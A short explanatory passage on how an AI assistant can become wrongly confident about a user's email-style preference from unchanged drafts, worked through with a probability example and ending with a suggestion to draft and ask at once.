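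Guessing early can also produce misleading evidence. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants short emails to clients, so it writes a short one. It assumes that a user who likes short emails would leave the draft unchanged 90% of the time, and a user who doesn't would do so only 10% of the time. Each unchanged draft multiplies the odds in favour of "short" by nine, so after two the assistant is more than 99% certain. But if the user doesn't want short emails and is busy enough to leave half of all unsuitable drafts unchanged, there is a one in four chance that both will go out unchanged. The assistant would then be almost certain of a preference the user doesn't hold, and would have little reason to ask about it.

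The assistant can often guess and ask at the same time. When the user first asks for an email to a client, the assistant could write a longer, more formal draft and add, "I made this more formal than your emails to colleagues. Should I do the same for other clients?" The user gets a draft immediately and can answer in one word. If the user ignores the question, the assistant should still treat the preference as unknown.
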